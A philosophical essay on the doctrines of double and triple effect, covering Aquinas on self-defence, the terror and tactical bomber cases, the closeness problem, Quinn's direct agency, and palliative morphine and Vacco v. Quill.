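# The Doctrines of Double and Triple Effect: Intention in the Moral Judgement of Harm

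## What the two doctrines claim

The doctrine of double effect is a principle in moral philosophy about actions that do both good and harm. Its defenders hold that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. Catholic theologians developed the principle over several centuries, and many secular philosophers now defend some form of it. They apply it mostly to questions about killing in self-defence, in war, in surgery on pregnant women and in the care of the dying. The doctrine of triple effect is a revision by the philosopher Frances Kamm, who published it in 2000 and has developed it since. Both doctrines concern whether an act is permissible, not whether the person who does it deserves blame or has a bad character.

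### One act with two effects

Discussions of double effect usually start with a passage on self-defence by the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas. Augustine had held that a private person may not kill to save his own life, but Aquinas disagreed. In *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense*, an article of his *Summa Theologiae* (CCEL's English text), he begins by observing that nothing hinders "one act from having two effects, only one of which is intended". A man who fights off an attacker may save his own life and kill the attacker with the same blow. According to Aquinas, the moral kind of an act depends on what the person intends, not on effects outside that intention. The defender intends to stay alive, as every creature naturally does, so the attacker's death does not by itself make the act unlawful.

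Aquinas sets two limits on this. First, a man who uses more violence than his defence requires acts unlawfully, even if his intention is good, because the act is out of proportion to its end. Second, a private person may not intend to kill the attacker. Aquinas allows only people with public authority, such as a soldier facing the enemy, to intend to kill, and only for the common good. Even they sin if they act from private hatred.

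Scholars disagree about whether this is already the modern doctrine, because they disagree about what Aquinas meant by "intend". The Jesuit scholar Vicente Alonso argued in 1937 that Aquinas used the word only for the final goal of an action. On that reading, Aquinas forbade the defender to kill for killing's sake but let him choose the attacker's death as a means of survival, which the modern doctrine forbids. Another Jesuit, Mangan, replied in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect* (1949) that Aquinas's article also describes soldiers who "intend" to kill and who refer the killing to the common good, so he must have used the word for means as well as for final goals. This is a good reply, although Mangan concedes that in another work Aquinas ties intention to the ultimate end. Whatever Aquinas meant, Cardinal Cajetan read him in the modern way at the start of the sixteenth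 century. Cajetan held that intention includes both ends and means, and he compared the attacker's death to the weakness that a medicine causes in a patient while it cures him.

### Mangan's four conditions

Philosophers still quote Mangan's formulation from the same article. A person may perform an act that he foresees will have both a good and a bad effect, provided that four conditions all hold. One of Mangan's examples, from the First Book of Machabees, illustrates each condition. Eleazar, a Jewish soldier, sees an elephant in royal harness among the enemy and believes that the hostile king is riding it. He fights his way under the elephant and kills it with his sword, knowing that it will crush him when it falls.

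1. The act in itself is good or at least indifferent. Eleazar attacks a war elephant in battle, which a soldier may do.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one. Eleazar aims to bring down the king, and he does not aim at his own death.
3. The bad effect does not produce the good one. The elephant's fall brings down the king and also crushes Eleazar. His death contributes nothing to the plan, which would have worked just as well had he rolled clear.
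4. There is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect. The defeat of a hostile king is weighty enough to set against the life of one soldier who offers it.

When a soldier throws himself on a live grenade to protect his companions, defenders of the doctrine often describe his death, too, as a side effect. Yet his body saves the others by absorbing the blast. Alison McIntyre's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports an argument by the philosopher Shelly Kagan. If somebody else shoved the soldier onto the grenade, we would certainly say that this person intended the harm as a means, and the description should not change when the soldier jumps by himself. A defender could reply that the soldier needs only the shielding and not the injury, but that reply leads to the closeness problem, the difficulty of separating a harm from the means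 it accompanies. If Kagan is right and the soldier still acts permissibly, something other than double effect must explain why.

In *The Principle of Double Effect*, Murphy (2013) takes "the act in itself" to mean the type of act, so that the condition excludes kinds of act that are wrong whatever good might follow. The phrase cannot refer to a bare bodily movement because, as he points out, an act without its intention is only physical motion, which no one can judge morally.

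The condition on means has a different difficulty. Roughley notes in *The Double Failure of 'Double Effect'* that, taken literally, the condition concerns what in fact causes what, regardless of what the agent had in mind. Suppose that the king was never on the elephant, and that his army fled because the sight of Eleazar's crushed body unnerved it. Eleazar's death would then have produced the good effect, and his act would count as wrong because of events he knew nothing about. Roughley concludes from a similar example that the literal reading is absurd and that the condition must concern how the agent believes the effects will come about. But then it singles out only the most common way of intending a bad effect, and Mangan has already excluded every way of intending one.

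Proportionality, the requirement that the good effect be weighty enough to justify the bad one, also involves more than counting lives. Mangan traces the first general treatment of the doctrine to a theological course written by the Carmelites of Salamanca in 1647. They held that the reason for acting must be graver when the evil is worse or more certain, when the act is a closer cause of it, and when there are fewer ways to prevent it afterwards. The bad effect may even be larger than the good one. *Failures of Just War Theory* (Kamm 2004) gives the case of someone who foreseeably kills a guilty aggressor to avoid being paralysed. Michael Walzer, writing on the ethics of war, argued that people who cause harm as a side effect must also accept some risk to themselves, or give up some benefit, to keep the harm small.

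### The absolute version and the weaker one

Traditional Catholic teaching combines the doctrine with an absolute prohibition on killing an innocent person as a means to any good end. Roughley regards this prohibition as extraneous to the core of the doctrine, which is a comparison between two ways of bringing about a harm. Murphy agrees that the principle does not itself settle which types of act are wrong, but he doubts that it would have any use if none were. The prohibition and the doctrine are historically connected because someone who believes that a certain kind of killing is never justified will eventually face a case in which every option leads to a death, and the doctrine offers a way to act without breaking the rule.

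Secular defenders usually hold a weaker version. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, describes it as a "stronger presumption" against acts in which harm to the innocent is intended than against comparable acts in which the same harm is a foreseen side effect. A strong enough reason can override this presumption. Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, wrote that choices the doctrine disfavours are "harder to justify" because, besides the harm, they involve an offensive presumption that the victim is available for one's purposes. Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless also defend a weaker, secular version in *Three Cheers for Double Effect*.

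The versions differ on how much good it takes to justify a given harm. On the weaker version, it takes more when the harm is a means than when it is a side effect, but a large enough good can justify either. On the absolute version, no amount of good can justify harm as a means. Both versions imply that, other things equal, harming as a means is harder to justify than harming as a side effect. This shared claim, the means principle, is the part of the doctrine suited to experiment, because it predicts how people will judge pairs of cases that differ only in whether the harm is a means or a side effect.

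Kamm argues that if using a person as a means only requires a stronger justification, as the weaker version holds, then it could be wrong to cause a very great harm as a side effect when one could reach the same goal by inflicting a much smaller harm as a means. A traditional defender would reject this conclusion.

### Intending, foreseeing and accepting

Most of the terms come from everyday speech, but philosophers use them more strictly. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, gave definitions that many later writers follow in substance. A person intends what he aims at, either as an end or as a means to an end. An end is what he is trying to achieve. A means is something he brings about because he believes it will help achieve the end. He may regret the means, as when a society confines dangerous people for its own safety. A side effect is a consequence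 he aims at neither as an end nor as a means. He foresees it if he expects it to happen.

In Roughley's example, Gill drinks several gins to get drunk, knowing that she risks an awful hangover. Being drunk is her end, drinking the gin is her means, and the hangover is a foreseen side effect. Roughley warns, however, that "merely foreseeing" poorly describes Gill's attitude. She could have stayed sober, but she chose the evening together with its probable consequences, and so accepted the hangover without aiming at it. The doctrine therefore rests on a contrast between aiming at an outcome and accepting it. Both attitudes are part of making a choice, so an agent who knowingly causes a side effect cannot dismiss it as something she only predicted.

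Intending an effect, in the strict sense, is easily confused with doing something intentionally. Murphy takes the distinction from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who separated acting with an intention from acting intentionally. Someone at a keyboard types certain words intentionally, with the further intention of writing an opening sentence. "Intentionally" describes the typing, while "with an intention" refers to what he wants to accomplish. In ordinary talk, people sometimes use "intentionally" more broadly, saying that a person brought about a side effect intentionally just because she knew it would happen and went ahead. A defender of double effect can accept that usage, since the doctrine depends on what the person aimed at, not on whether the word "intentionally" applies.

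Philosophers use "intentionality" for a different concept, the property of being about something, which thoughts, wishes and fears have. Gill's dread of tomorrow's headache has intentionality because it is about the headache, but she does not intend the headache.

### Three misreadings

McIntyre lists three common misinterpretations of the doctrine, one of which is that a harm is permissible so long as nobody intended it. Foot had already answered this with the case of merchants who knowingly sold poisonous oil for cooking. The merchants could say that nobody's death was part of their plan, but they would still be murderers, because earning a living does not come close to justifying the deaths. McIntyre's own example is a doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. Proportionality rules out both acts. Kamm goes further and treats the doctrine's conditions as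 necessary but not sufficient for permissibility, so an act may satisfy all of them and still be wrong on other grounds.

People also confuse the doctrine with the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. Cases from Foot's article show that a person can either intend or merely foresee a harm, whether they do it or allow it.

| | The agent aims at the death | The agent foresees the death without aiming at it |
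|---|---|---|
| The agent causes the death | Gravediggers short of work pass on poisonous oil to create orders for graves | Merchants sell the same oil for profit |
| The agent allows the death | Someone withholds food from a starving beggar because researchers need bodies | Doctors withhold a scarce drug from one patient in order to save five others with it |

Double effect concerns the difference between intending harm and merely foreseeing it, which is separate from the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. Foot had once found the arguments for double effect conclusive. By 1967 she thought that much of their appeal came from the distinction between doing and allowing, and that a stricter duty to avoid injuring people than to help them explained the examples better.

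The remaining misreading is that causing harm as a means is wrong because intending harm is always wrong in itself. Surgeons amputate limbs to save lives, and a dentist may probe a tooth until the patient says where it hurts. Both intentionally cause harm as a means, and both can regret it. The amputation also shows a gap in Mangan's wording. Losing a leg is a bad effect, and removing it saves the patient, so a reader who counted every harm as an "evil effect" would have to forbid the operation. The conditions rely on some account of which harms a person may not ordinarily inflict for a good end. Defenders of the doctrine generally have in mind grave harms to innocent people, above all death, and not surgery done for the patient's own benefit.

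### Two trolley cases and a third effect

Foot's article also included the case of a runaway tram whose driver could steer it towards five men or towards one. Judith Jarvis Thomson later developed it into two cases that philosophers and psychologists have used ever since.

In Switch, a runaway trolley is heading for five people who cannot escape, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track where one person is standing. If he does, the five live and the one dies.

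In Footbridge, the trolley is again heading for five people, and a bystander can save them only by pushing a man into its path. The man's body stops the trolley, and the collision kills him.

On the usual analysis, the death in Switch is a foreseen side effect, because diverting the trolley would save the five even if the side track were empty. In Footbridge the bystander needs the trolley to hit the man, so he uses the man as a means.

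According to Liao's *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect* (2008), Kamm's doctrine adds that a person can act because an effect will occur without acting in order for it to occur, and so without necessarily intending it.

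## Two bombers: which harms count as intended

Philosophers usually test the meaning of "intended" with two imaginary pilots. A terror bomber attacks a town to kill civilians, because their deaths will weaken the enemy's will to fight. A tactical bomber attacks a munitions factory, knowing that the raid will kill civilians who live beside it. Defenders of double effect hold that the terror bomber acts wrongly but that the tactical bomber may act permissibly. McIntyre writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that many consider this pair the least controversial illustration of the doctrine.

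In *Morality and Consequences*, his 1980 Tanner Lectures, Jonathan Bennett removed the other differences that might explain the verdict. Both of his pilots expect, with equal confidence, to kill ten thousand civilians, and both raids do the same amount of good. If the terror bomber still acts worse, the reason must have something to do with what he intends.

Both kinds of raid took place in the Second World War. According to Di Nucci's *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, British orders of June 1940 required aircrews to identify and aim at their targets, and forbade indiscriminate bombing. By November, Bomber Command had instructions simply to aim at the centre of a city. In July 1943 Churchill told the House of Commons about "the systematic shattering of German cities". Writers on double effect discussed the raids during the war.

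### How a plan shows what a pilot intends

The philosopher Michael Bratman gave the example its most detailed form in 1987. His terror bomber plans to bomb a school, killing the children and terrorising the population. His tactical bomber, whom he calls Strategic Bomber, plans to bomb a munitions plant next to a school. This pilot knows that the children will die and has worried about it a good deal, but has concluded that the damage to the enemy's war effort outweighs their deaths.

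Bratman thinks of intentions as parts of plans. Someone who intends a result treats it as settled and organises further thinking around it, so an observer can look for three signs of intention.

Someone who intends a result has to work out how to bring it about. The terror bomber has to work out when the school will be full and which bombs will bring down its roof. The tactical bomber has to work out how to hit the plant, but not how to kill the children, because his plan doesn't depend on their deaths. The paper *Contrastive Intentions* applies Bratman's marks of intention to a man called Ben, who foresees that he will kill a family, and likewise observes that Ben is under no pressure to find a means that will guarantee their deaths.

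An intention also guides further effort. If the first bombs miss the school, the terror bomber has a reason to try again. If the tactical bomber destroys the plant and the children survive, he can fly home, and he may well be relieved.

The third mark is that an intention rules out conflicting plans. Suppose a commander proposes dropping leaflets before the raid to tell everyone near the target to leave. The terror bomber must reject the idea, since an empty school would defeat his purpose. The tactical bomber might also reject it because the leaflets would alert the anti-aircraft gunners, but he would not count the children's escape as a drawback.

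The two pilots therefore differ in how they reason and what they are disposed to do, not merely in how they would describe their raids. Bratman did not offer this as a defence of double effect. In a passage reproduced in The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, he says that his main interest is "the commonsense psychology" and that one can accept the distinction without giving it so much moral weight. He also allows that the tactical bomber kills the children intentionally, in the loose sense of doing it knowingly.

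Di Nucci objects that the story leaves too much open. Suppose both pilots want to weaken the enemy, both believe that either killing the children or destroying the plant would do so, and neither event can happen without the other. It is then unclear why their intentions differ at all, and we may be blaming the terror bomber for gratuitously choosing the children as his target. Or suppose the school is the only target the terror bomber has. Bratman concedes that the tactical bomber might also have bombed it in that position. This second case seems to me less of a problem for the doctrine than Di Nucci thinks, because what a pilot would have done in other circumstances bears on his character, while double effect concerns whether this raid is permissible. Di Nucci also reports that he tested experimentally for the supposed difference in people's moral intuitions and found no evidence of it.

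### Bennett's test question

Bennett tries to capture the difference by asking each pilot whether they would have been less likely to carry out the raid if they had believed that no civilians would die. This is a version of the counterfactual test, which counts an effect as intended if the agent would not have acted had the act not produced it. The terror bomber should answer yes and the tactical bomber no. Bennett finds that they give these answers on only one of three readings of the question.

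| What the pilot imagines | Terror bomber | Tactical bomber |
|---|---|---|
| No civilians die, and his other beliefs stay as they are | Goes ahead, because he still expects morale to fall | Goes ahead, because he still expects to destroy the factory |
| No civilians die, and he revises all his beliefs about causes and effects to fit | Calls off the raid, because morale will not fall | Calls off the raid, because he thinks no bomb could destroy the factory without killing civilians |
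| No civilians die, and he revises only his beliefs about what their deaths would have caused | Calls off the raid, because morale will not fall | Goes ahead, because the deaths do not cause the factory's destruction |

Bennett accepts the last reading as the best available account of what each man intends, but he cannot see why it should matter morally that the deaths lie on the terror bomber's causal path to his goal and branch off from the tactical bomber's. The pilots are alike in most of the ways that people think separate them morally. Both will be glad to hear that many civilians have died, the tactical bomber because the news is evidence that his bombs hit the factory. Both are also reluctant, since each would rather reach his goal without killing anyone.

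Bennett has more trouble with persistence, Bratman's second mark. Suppose you are the civilian and you survive the bombing. The terror bomber, unlike the tactical bomber, now has a reason to drop another bomb on you. Bennett replies that the doctrine is supposed to hold even when both pilots are certain of the outcome, so that nobody needs a second bomb. He adds that the tactical bomber has also used his skill to keep to a course that includes your death, despite political opposition and air defences. This is true, but certainty of success does not change the structure of a plan. Only the terror bomber has organised his efforts around your death. It is still disputed whether that makes a killing harder to justify.

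Some defenders answer that the terror bomber aims at evil. Nelkin and Rickless object that this explanation is circular if "evil" means something morally wrong. If it means something bad for a person, then surgeons also aim at evil whenever they amputate a leg.

### Civilians who only need to seem dead

Bennett's other objection challenges the claim that the terror bomber intends to kill anyone. To lower morale, he needs the enemy to believe that the civilians are dead. Their bodies need only be "inoperative" for long enough to create that belief, and the belief need only last until the war ends. If the civilians miraculously revived after the surrender, the plan would still have succeeded. The bomber knows they will not revive, but on the counterfactual test their permanent death is a foreseen side effect.

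Bennett gives a harmless parallel to show that this is not just a trick with the word "dead". A politician sets out to break up a trade union so that it cannot call a strike in December. He is sure that the union will never recover, but he cares only about December. He seems to intend the month of disorder and merely expect the permanent collapse. A defender of double effect could refuse to divide permanent changes into a temporary part and a remainder, but would then have to give up this sensible description of the politician. Bennett himself calls the result about the civilians absurd. He concludes that nobody has a theory of what is "intended as a means" that is firm enough to base moral judgements on.

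Delaney's *Two Cheers for "Closeness"* describes a general pattern in which a bad effect that looks intended turns out to be only foreseen, and what the agent intends is a neutral effect closely connected to it. Foot had already given an example in 1967. A fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, the water is rising behind him, and the trapped explorers have dynamite. They might argue that they did not want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". Foot thought defenders of double effect would rightly reject this excuse but would have trouble saying how close to an agent's aim a harm must be to count as part of it. FitzPatrick's *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"* (2006) presents the objection as a charge of arbitrariness: anyone who can use the distinction to excuse some harmful acts can use it just as well to excuse others.

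The same difficulty arises in a traditional medical comparison. Catholic moralists have generally allowed a surgeon to remove a pregnant woman's cancerous womb, although the fetus will die, because the death is a side effect of treating the cancer. They have not allowed a surgeon to save a woman in labour by crushing the child's head. Yet this surgeon only needs to change the shape of the head. He would still have operated if he had believed that the child would survive, so by Bennett's test he does not intend its death.

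According to McIntyre, it is hard to see why the death is not a side effect in both the abortion and the hysterectomy, and equally hard to see why it is not part of the means in both. Bennett argues that a ban on intentional killing condemns neither operation, while a ban on all killing condemns both. The difficulty arises only for people who permit the hysterectomy but forbid the abortion.

### Counting more harms as intended

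*Plans and their Accomplishment* replies to Bennett that the terror bomber does intend the civilians' deaths, because he has chosen to make them seem dead by killing them. This reply has the advantage of considering the plan he actually adopted rather than the least that would have served his purpose. But the same work concedes that the reply does not handle more sophisticated cases. A case devised by David Lewis, and reproduced in *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp 1993), shows why. Enemy leaders watching from far away will take the explosion over a city as proof that the city is destroyed. The explosion comes an instant before it kills anyone, so the bomber has already produced the appearance he wanted when the deaths occur, and they are not his means of producing it.

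Another defender, Charles Fried, argued that shooting, stabbing or blowing up a man just is harming him, so nobody can intend the one without the other. Bennett gives the counterexample of a man who pulls a trigger and unintentionally kills his wife. His pulling the trigger is the same act as his killing her, but he intends only to pull the trigger. FitzPatrick replies with a narrower relation than Fried's, distinguishing harms that an intended state of affairs constitutes from harms that it merely causes. Being blown to pieces constitutes a man's death, whereas a wound might cause it. This distinction works well for the explorers in the cave, but it helps less with Lewis's bomber. He needs only an explosion above the city, which causes the deaths without constituting them.

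Gilbert Harman suggested that ordinary people do not divide their aims so finely. A pilot who has never distinguished killing civilians from making them seem dead intends both together. Bennett accepts this but thinks it helps only a little, because the problem returns as soon as the pilot thinks of the distinction, even if a philosopher suggested it to him. A terror bomber could then improve his moral position just by learning the distinction. *Byproducts, Side-Effects, and the Law of War* (2023) discusses this "sophisticated" bomber because of his implications for humanitarian law. Double effect is meant to explain why the law distinguishes terror bombing from strategic bombing, and that explanation is in doubt if a pilot can adjust his intentions to exclude the deaths.

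Extending the scope of intention also creates a problem, which McMahan illustrates with self-defence. Aquinas's defender may be able to stop his attacker only with a blow that will kill him. Many theorists say that he intends to incapacitate the attacker and that the death is a side effect. But if the terror bomber intends deaths because killing is his means of making people seem dead, then the defender intends a death because killing is his means of incapacitating the attacker. Appeals to closeness have the same consequence. But McMahan also warns that a very narrow conception of intended means makes the doctrine "limitlessly permissive". A proponent of the doctrine could give up the idea that double effect explains self-defence and justify it by the attacker's own wrongdoing, but this would be a considerable concession, since the doctrine began as an explanation of self-defence.

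### Quinn's direct and indirect agency

Quinn proposed to stop asking whether the agent intends the harm. He asked instead whether the agent intends to involve the victim in something that turns out to be harmful. An agent exercises what he called harmful direct agency when the following are all true:

- The agent deliberately involves the victims in something.
- He does so to further his purpose "precisely by way of their being so involved".
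- Harm comes to them at least partly from that involvement.

Agency is indirect if the agent intends no such involvement for the victims, or if the involvement he intends does not contribute to their harm. Quinn held that direct agency needs a greater benefit to justify it than indirect agency does. Agency can be direct even if the harm is neither useful to the agent nor especially close to whatever is useful.

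Quinn's account gives the traditional answers without asking whether the civilians must die or only seem dead. The terror bomber needs the civilians under his bombs, and the bombs kill them, so he acts directly. The tactical bomber has no use for the civilians. The surgeon who crushes a child's head must do something to the child to save the mother, whereas the surgeon who removes a cancerous womb would do the same if it were empty. Quinn also had an answer to Lewis, whose bomber may not need to injure anyone but does need to explode bombs over a populated city, which involves the people in it.

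Fischer and colleagues doubt that Quinn has escaped the closeness problem. In one of their cases, Jack is in the library and wants to ask Mary for a date, but would feel awkward with Sam sitting there. He lures Sam away with a false story about music at a coffeehouse, knowing that drunk drivers are racing on the road and that one of them will kill Sam, which is what happens. Jack's agency is direct, because he deliberately involved Sam in something for his own purposes and Sam was harmed as a result. Yet Sam's death plays no part in Jack's plan, which seems to have the same structure as the tactical bomber's.

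Quinn might reply that the harm must come from the aspect of the victim's involvement that serves the agent's purpose. This would exclude Jack, who needs only Sam's absence from the library, which kills nobody. But it would also exclude the terror bomber, who needs the civilians only to seem dead, which doesn't kill them either. This is a serious objection, because any rule that separates the two cases would need a standard for how closely the harm and the useful involvement must be connected, and Quinn had hoped to avoid setting one.

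Their next cases rely on Quinn's definition referring to what actually happens. Someone sends Mary to carry a black box away from some valuable books without telling her that it contains a bomb, and the bomb kills her. This is direct agency. In a variant, he sends her with a steel case to put the books in, expecting the bomb to kill her while she is near it. She forgets her instructions, carries off the bomb and dies. The involvement he intended never took place, so on Quinn's wording his agency is indirect, and Mary's mistake makes his conduct easier to justify. Quinn could probably avoid this by judging the agent's plan at the time of acting, much as Roughley recommends for Mangan's condition on means. Fischer and colleagues reply that Quinn's definition of indirect agency makes sense only after the event. That is a reason to rewrite the definition, but it doesn't refute the idea behind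 it.

No such revision helps with their last bomber. As his plane begins its final approach, an automated and irreversible process produces an optical illusion that convinces the enemy leaders that the city has fallen. The bombs then drop and kill everyone. The illusion achieves the bomber's aim before the civilians are involved, so his agency is indirect. Quinn would have to treat him more leniently than Lewis's bomber, and it is hard to believe that an illusion and a fraction of a second's difference in timing could justify that.

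### The soldier and the grenade

A soldier who throws himself on a grenade exercises direct agency on Quinn's definition, because he deliberately puts his body in the way of the blast that kills him. So does the man who, in Kagan's variant, shoves him onto it. Quinn can therefore describe both deaths in the same way, but he can no longer cite indirect agency to explain why jumping is permissible. McIntyre finds the same difficulty in risky surgery and in the case of a parent who throws a child from a burning building. In both, the rescuer deliberately exposes someone to a risk of death as the means of rescue.

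Quinn can still distinguish the jump from the shove. He disfavours direct agency because the agent presumes that the victim is available for his purposes, but a soldier who jumps offers his own life and presumes nothing about anyone else's. Fischer and colleagues also note that Quinn limits his principle to acts that violate someone's rights. Without that limit, a commander who orders his troops into a justified battle would count as acting directly against those who die. The limit exempts the soldier who jumps but not the man who shoves him. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article suggested that double effect might be easier to defend if it did not have to cover self-sacrifice and self-defence.

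Reibetanz (1998) objects to this use of the agent's reasons because people can perform some intuitively permissible acts for the same reasons that Quinn finds offensive. If those reasons make an act wrong, they also rule out some acts that double effect is supposed to permit. A defender could answer that such a person reasons badly while acting permissibly, but Quinn's explanation would then be more about the person than the act.

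Nobody has found a solution to the closeness problem that satisfies most participants in the debate. In *So Close, Yet So Far* (2015), Nelkin and Rickless examined the proposed solutions and judged that they fall short. Their judgment carries some weight because they support the doctrine. McMahan has offered a further revision of Quinn's principle. Stuchlik replied to Nelkin and Rickless in *The Closeness Problem for Double Effect* (2017) and returned to the subject in a book chapter, *The Closeness Problem* (2021). He acknowledges that it has proved extremely difficult to specify a criterion for what is "too close" to harm.

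### What else a bomber owes to civilians

Even if philosophers agreed about what each pilot intends, they would not yet know whether the tactical bomber may drop his bombs. Walzer's condition, that he accept some risk or disadvantage to keep the harm small, could require a lot of him. He might have to fly lower to aim better, or wait until the school has closed for the day, even if the factory will be better defended by then. Bratman describes the tactical bomber as having worried about the children, but does not say whether he looked for a way to spare them.

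The law is more specific. McIntyre cites the International Committee of the Red Cross's published rules of customary international humanitarian law, which prohibit attacks that target civilians and also impose duties on those who attack military targets. Rule 15 requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians and all feasible precautions to avoid, or at least minimise, incidental deaths. Rule 20 requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Rule 24 requires whoever controls the area to move civilians away from military objectives as far as feasible, so the government that runs a munitions plant beside a school has duties to the children too. McIntyre notes that the usual story of the tactical bomber never mentions warning or evacuation. A pilot could satisfy double effect, including proportionality, and still break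 these rules.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon has proposed a rule for war that does not mention intention. According to Pomona College's course notes *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), the rule permits deadly force only where it is very likely to bring a military advantage, such as the destruction of combatants or war materials, and where the expected harm to noncombatants is minimised and proportionate. The rule may not prohibit terror bombing, according to the notes, because getting the enemy to surrender looks like a military advantage.

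A duty to warn would rule out many terror bombings even if the closeness problem remained unsolved. A pilot who needs the civilians only to seem dead still needs them in the town when the bombs fall, so he cannot warn them effectively and keep his plan. The tactical bomber often can, because he can destroy the factory even if the school is empty. But the exception in Rule 20 is open to abuse, since either pilot may claim that his raid depends on surprise.

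## Pain relief for a dying patient: whether intention can make an act wrong

The two pilots aim at different targets, so their raids may differ morally for reasons other than intention. A pair of medical cases avoids this problem. Two doctors each have a patient who is close to death and in severe pain. Each gives the same large dose of morphine, which causes the patient to die some hours earlier. Dr Reed gives the drug to relieve the pain, and expects the earlier death as a side effect. Dr Moss gives it to kill his patient, because he thinks death is the surest way to end her suffering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes a similar pair among the standard applications of double effect. The traditional verdict is that Reed acts permissibly and Moss does not.

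If that verdict is right, intention alone can make an act wrong, because the doctors do the same thing to patients in the same condition. If it is mistaken, Moss's injection was as permissible as Reed's, though we may still learn something about Moss from his intention.

Both doctors want the suffering to stop, so Moss is not malicious. They differ only in that the death is part of Moss's means. A doctor who killed for an inheritance would be a worse test, because his end would also be bad. McIntyre (2004), in *The Double Life of Double Effect*, stresses that the doctrine addresses well-intentioned people who want to know whether they may cause a serious harm for the sake of a good end.

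Bratman's mark of persistence separates the two doctors, because if the patient fell into a comfortable sleep and lived until morning, only Moss would have a reason to inject again. Real doctors may be harder to classify. McIntyre quotes a palliative care physician whose patient moaned for seventeen hours after sedation began. The physician felt that the dosing guidelines had "senselessly delayed" the end. His remark leaves it unclear whether he wanted the moaning to stop or the patient to die, and he may not have known himself.

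### What morphine does to dying patients

The example assumes that enough morphine to control a dying patient's pain is likely to shorten her life, usually by slowing her breathing. Specialists have said for decades that this is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Sykes and Thorns's 2003 review of many studies, which supports the specialists. Susan Anderson Fohr (1998), in *The Double Effect of Pain Medication*, had already reported a broad consensus that opioids rarely depress breathing when doctors use them properly, adjusting the dose to the patient's symptoms (titration) instead of giving a large amount at once.

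*The Medical Exception to the Prohibition of Killing* finds that morphine risks shortening life only in large overdoses. Pain may harm a patient's chances of survival, so adequate morphine might postpone her death slightly. According to the paper, most experts take a similar view of benzodiazepines, the sedatives doctors use to keep some dying patients unconscious. The paper describes its discussion of intention as a contribution to "counterfactual medical ethics and law only".

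Nobody can run a trial that denies pain relief to a random half of dying patients, so this evidence comes mostly from weaker kinds of comparison, which could miss a small effect on survival. But there seems to be no good evidence that opioids given for pain hasten death, and the belief that they do is harmful. Fohr argues that it leads doctors to undertreat pain, and that citing double effect to justify opioids makes the problem worse by implying that the drugs are dangerous.

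The correction also makes cases like Reed's and Moss's hard to find on a real ward. If they titrate the dose, neither is likely to shorten a life, and Moss fails to do what he intended. If they give a large overdose, Reed has probably given more than the pain required. She then violates a requirement, shared by McIntyre and Walzer, to keep the side effect as small as possible. McIntyre adds that a justification that was once adequate can become inadequate as pain control improves. The comparison therefore requires a patient whose pain only a lethal dose can relieve.

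Philosophers can stipulate such a patient, and a moral principle should cover her case. But many people who find the traditional verdict obvious were probably thinking of ordinary pain relief, and they may be less confident about a rare emergency. McIntyre also warns that a doctor who is told an earlier death is "only a side effect" may conclude that she can stop worrying about it, and may stop monitoring the patient or adjusting the dose. McIntyre calls this a shocking way to practise ordinary palliative care, because patients who accept a risk of dying sooner may still highly value the time they have left.

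### *Vacco v. Quill*

Judges have also relied on the distinction between the two doctors, most prominently in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Vacco v. Quill* (1997). New York made it a crime to help someone commit suicide, but allowed every competent patient to refuse life-saving treatment. Three doctors and three gravely ill patients sued the state, and all three patients died before the case ended. One of the doctors, Timothy Quill, had already faced a criminal investigation, according to Lyons's *In Incognito* (2005). He had published an essay about a terminally ill patient who committed suicide with barbiturates he had prescribed.

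The plaintiffs relied on the constitutional rule that states must treat like cases alike. A dying patient on life support could hasten her death by having the machines removed, but an equally ill patient who needed no machines could not hasten hers with a prescription. A federal appeals court agreed that this difference was irrational, because it considered ending life support "nothing more nor less than assisted suicide". The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision.

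Chief Justice Rehnquist's majority opinion distinguished the cases by causation and by intent. When a patient refuses treatment, her disease kills her, but when she swallows a lethal prescription, the drug does. A doctor who withdraws treatment may intend only to respect the patient's wishes, and a doctor who gives strong painkillers may intend only to ease her pain. A doctor who assists a suicide must intend that the patient die, according to testimony by the physician Leon Kass that the majority adopted. The opinion added that the law has long distinguished acting "because of" an end from acting "in spite of" a foreseen consequence. It quoted another judge's example of General Eisenhower, who knew that he was sending many soldiers to certain death in Normandy but whose purpose was to liberate Europe. (This is not Kamm's "because", which need not involve aiming at the effect.)

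The *Vacco* majority named the doctrine in a footnote, writing that a state may permit palliative care with the "foreseen but unintended 'double effect'" of hastening death. Lyons found 140 earlier published American decisions that used the phrase "double effect". Only seven used it in the philosophical sense, and none of those seven rested on the principle. He nevertheless defends the majority, arguing that American judges had long reasoned this way without using the name. That is plausible for the distinction between purpose and knowledge, which is common in criminal law, but it is less clear that those judges also accepted the means principle.

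Justice Stevens agreed with the result but doubted that intent separates the cases so clearly. McIntyre quotes him as writing that a doctor who prescribes lethal medication may seek only to ease the patient's suffering and comply with her wishes. A defender of double effect can reply, in part, that if the drug ends the suffering by ending the patient's life, her death is a means, however kind the purpose. McIntyre makes the same point with the terror bomber, who could also say that he wanted only to bring about a surrender.

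Stevens still has a good case against Kass's claim that the doctor must intend the death. A prescription only gives the patient the option of dying. In CBS News' *Medical Aid in Dying law takes effect in N.Y*, New York legislator Amy Paulin says that many people who qualify for the medication will never take it, but that having the choice can comfort them. A doctor could prescribe it for that comfort and hope the patient never takes it. Under double effect, a death would then be a side effect of the prescription, although the patient who takes the drug plainly intends to die.

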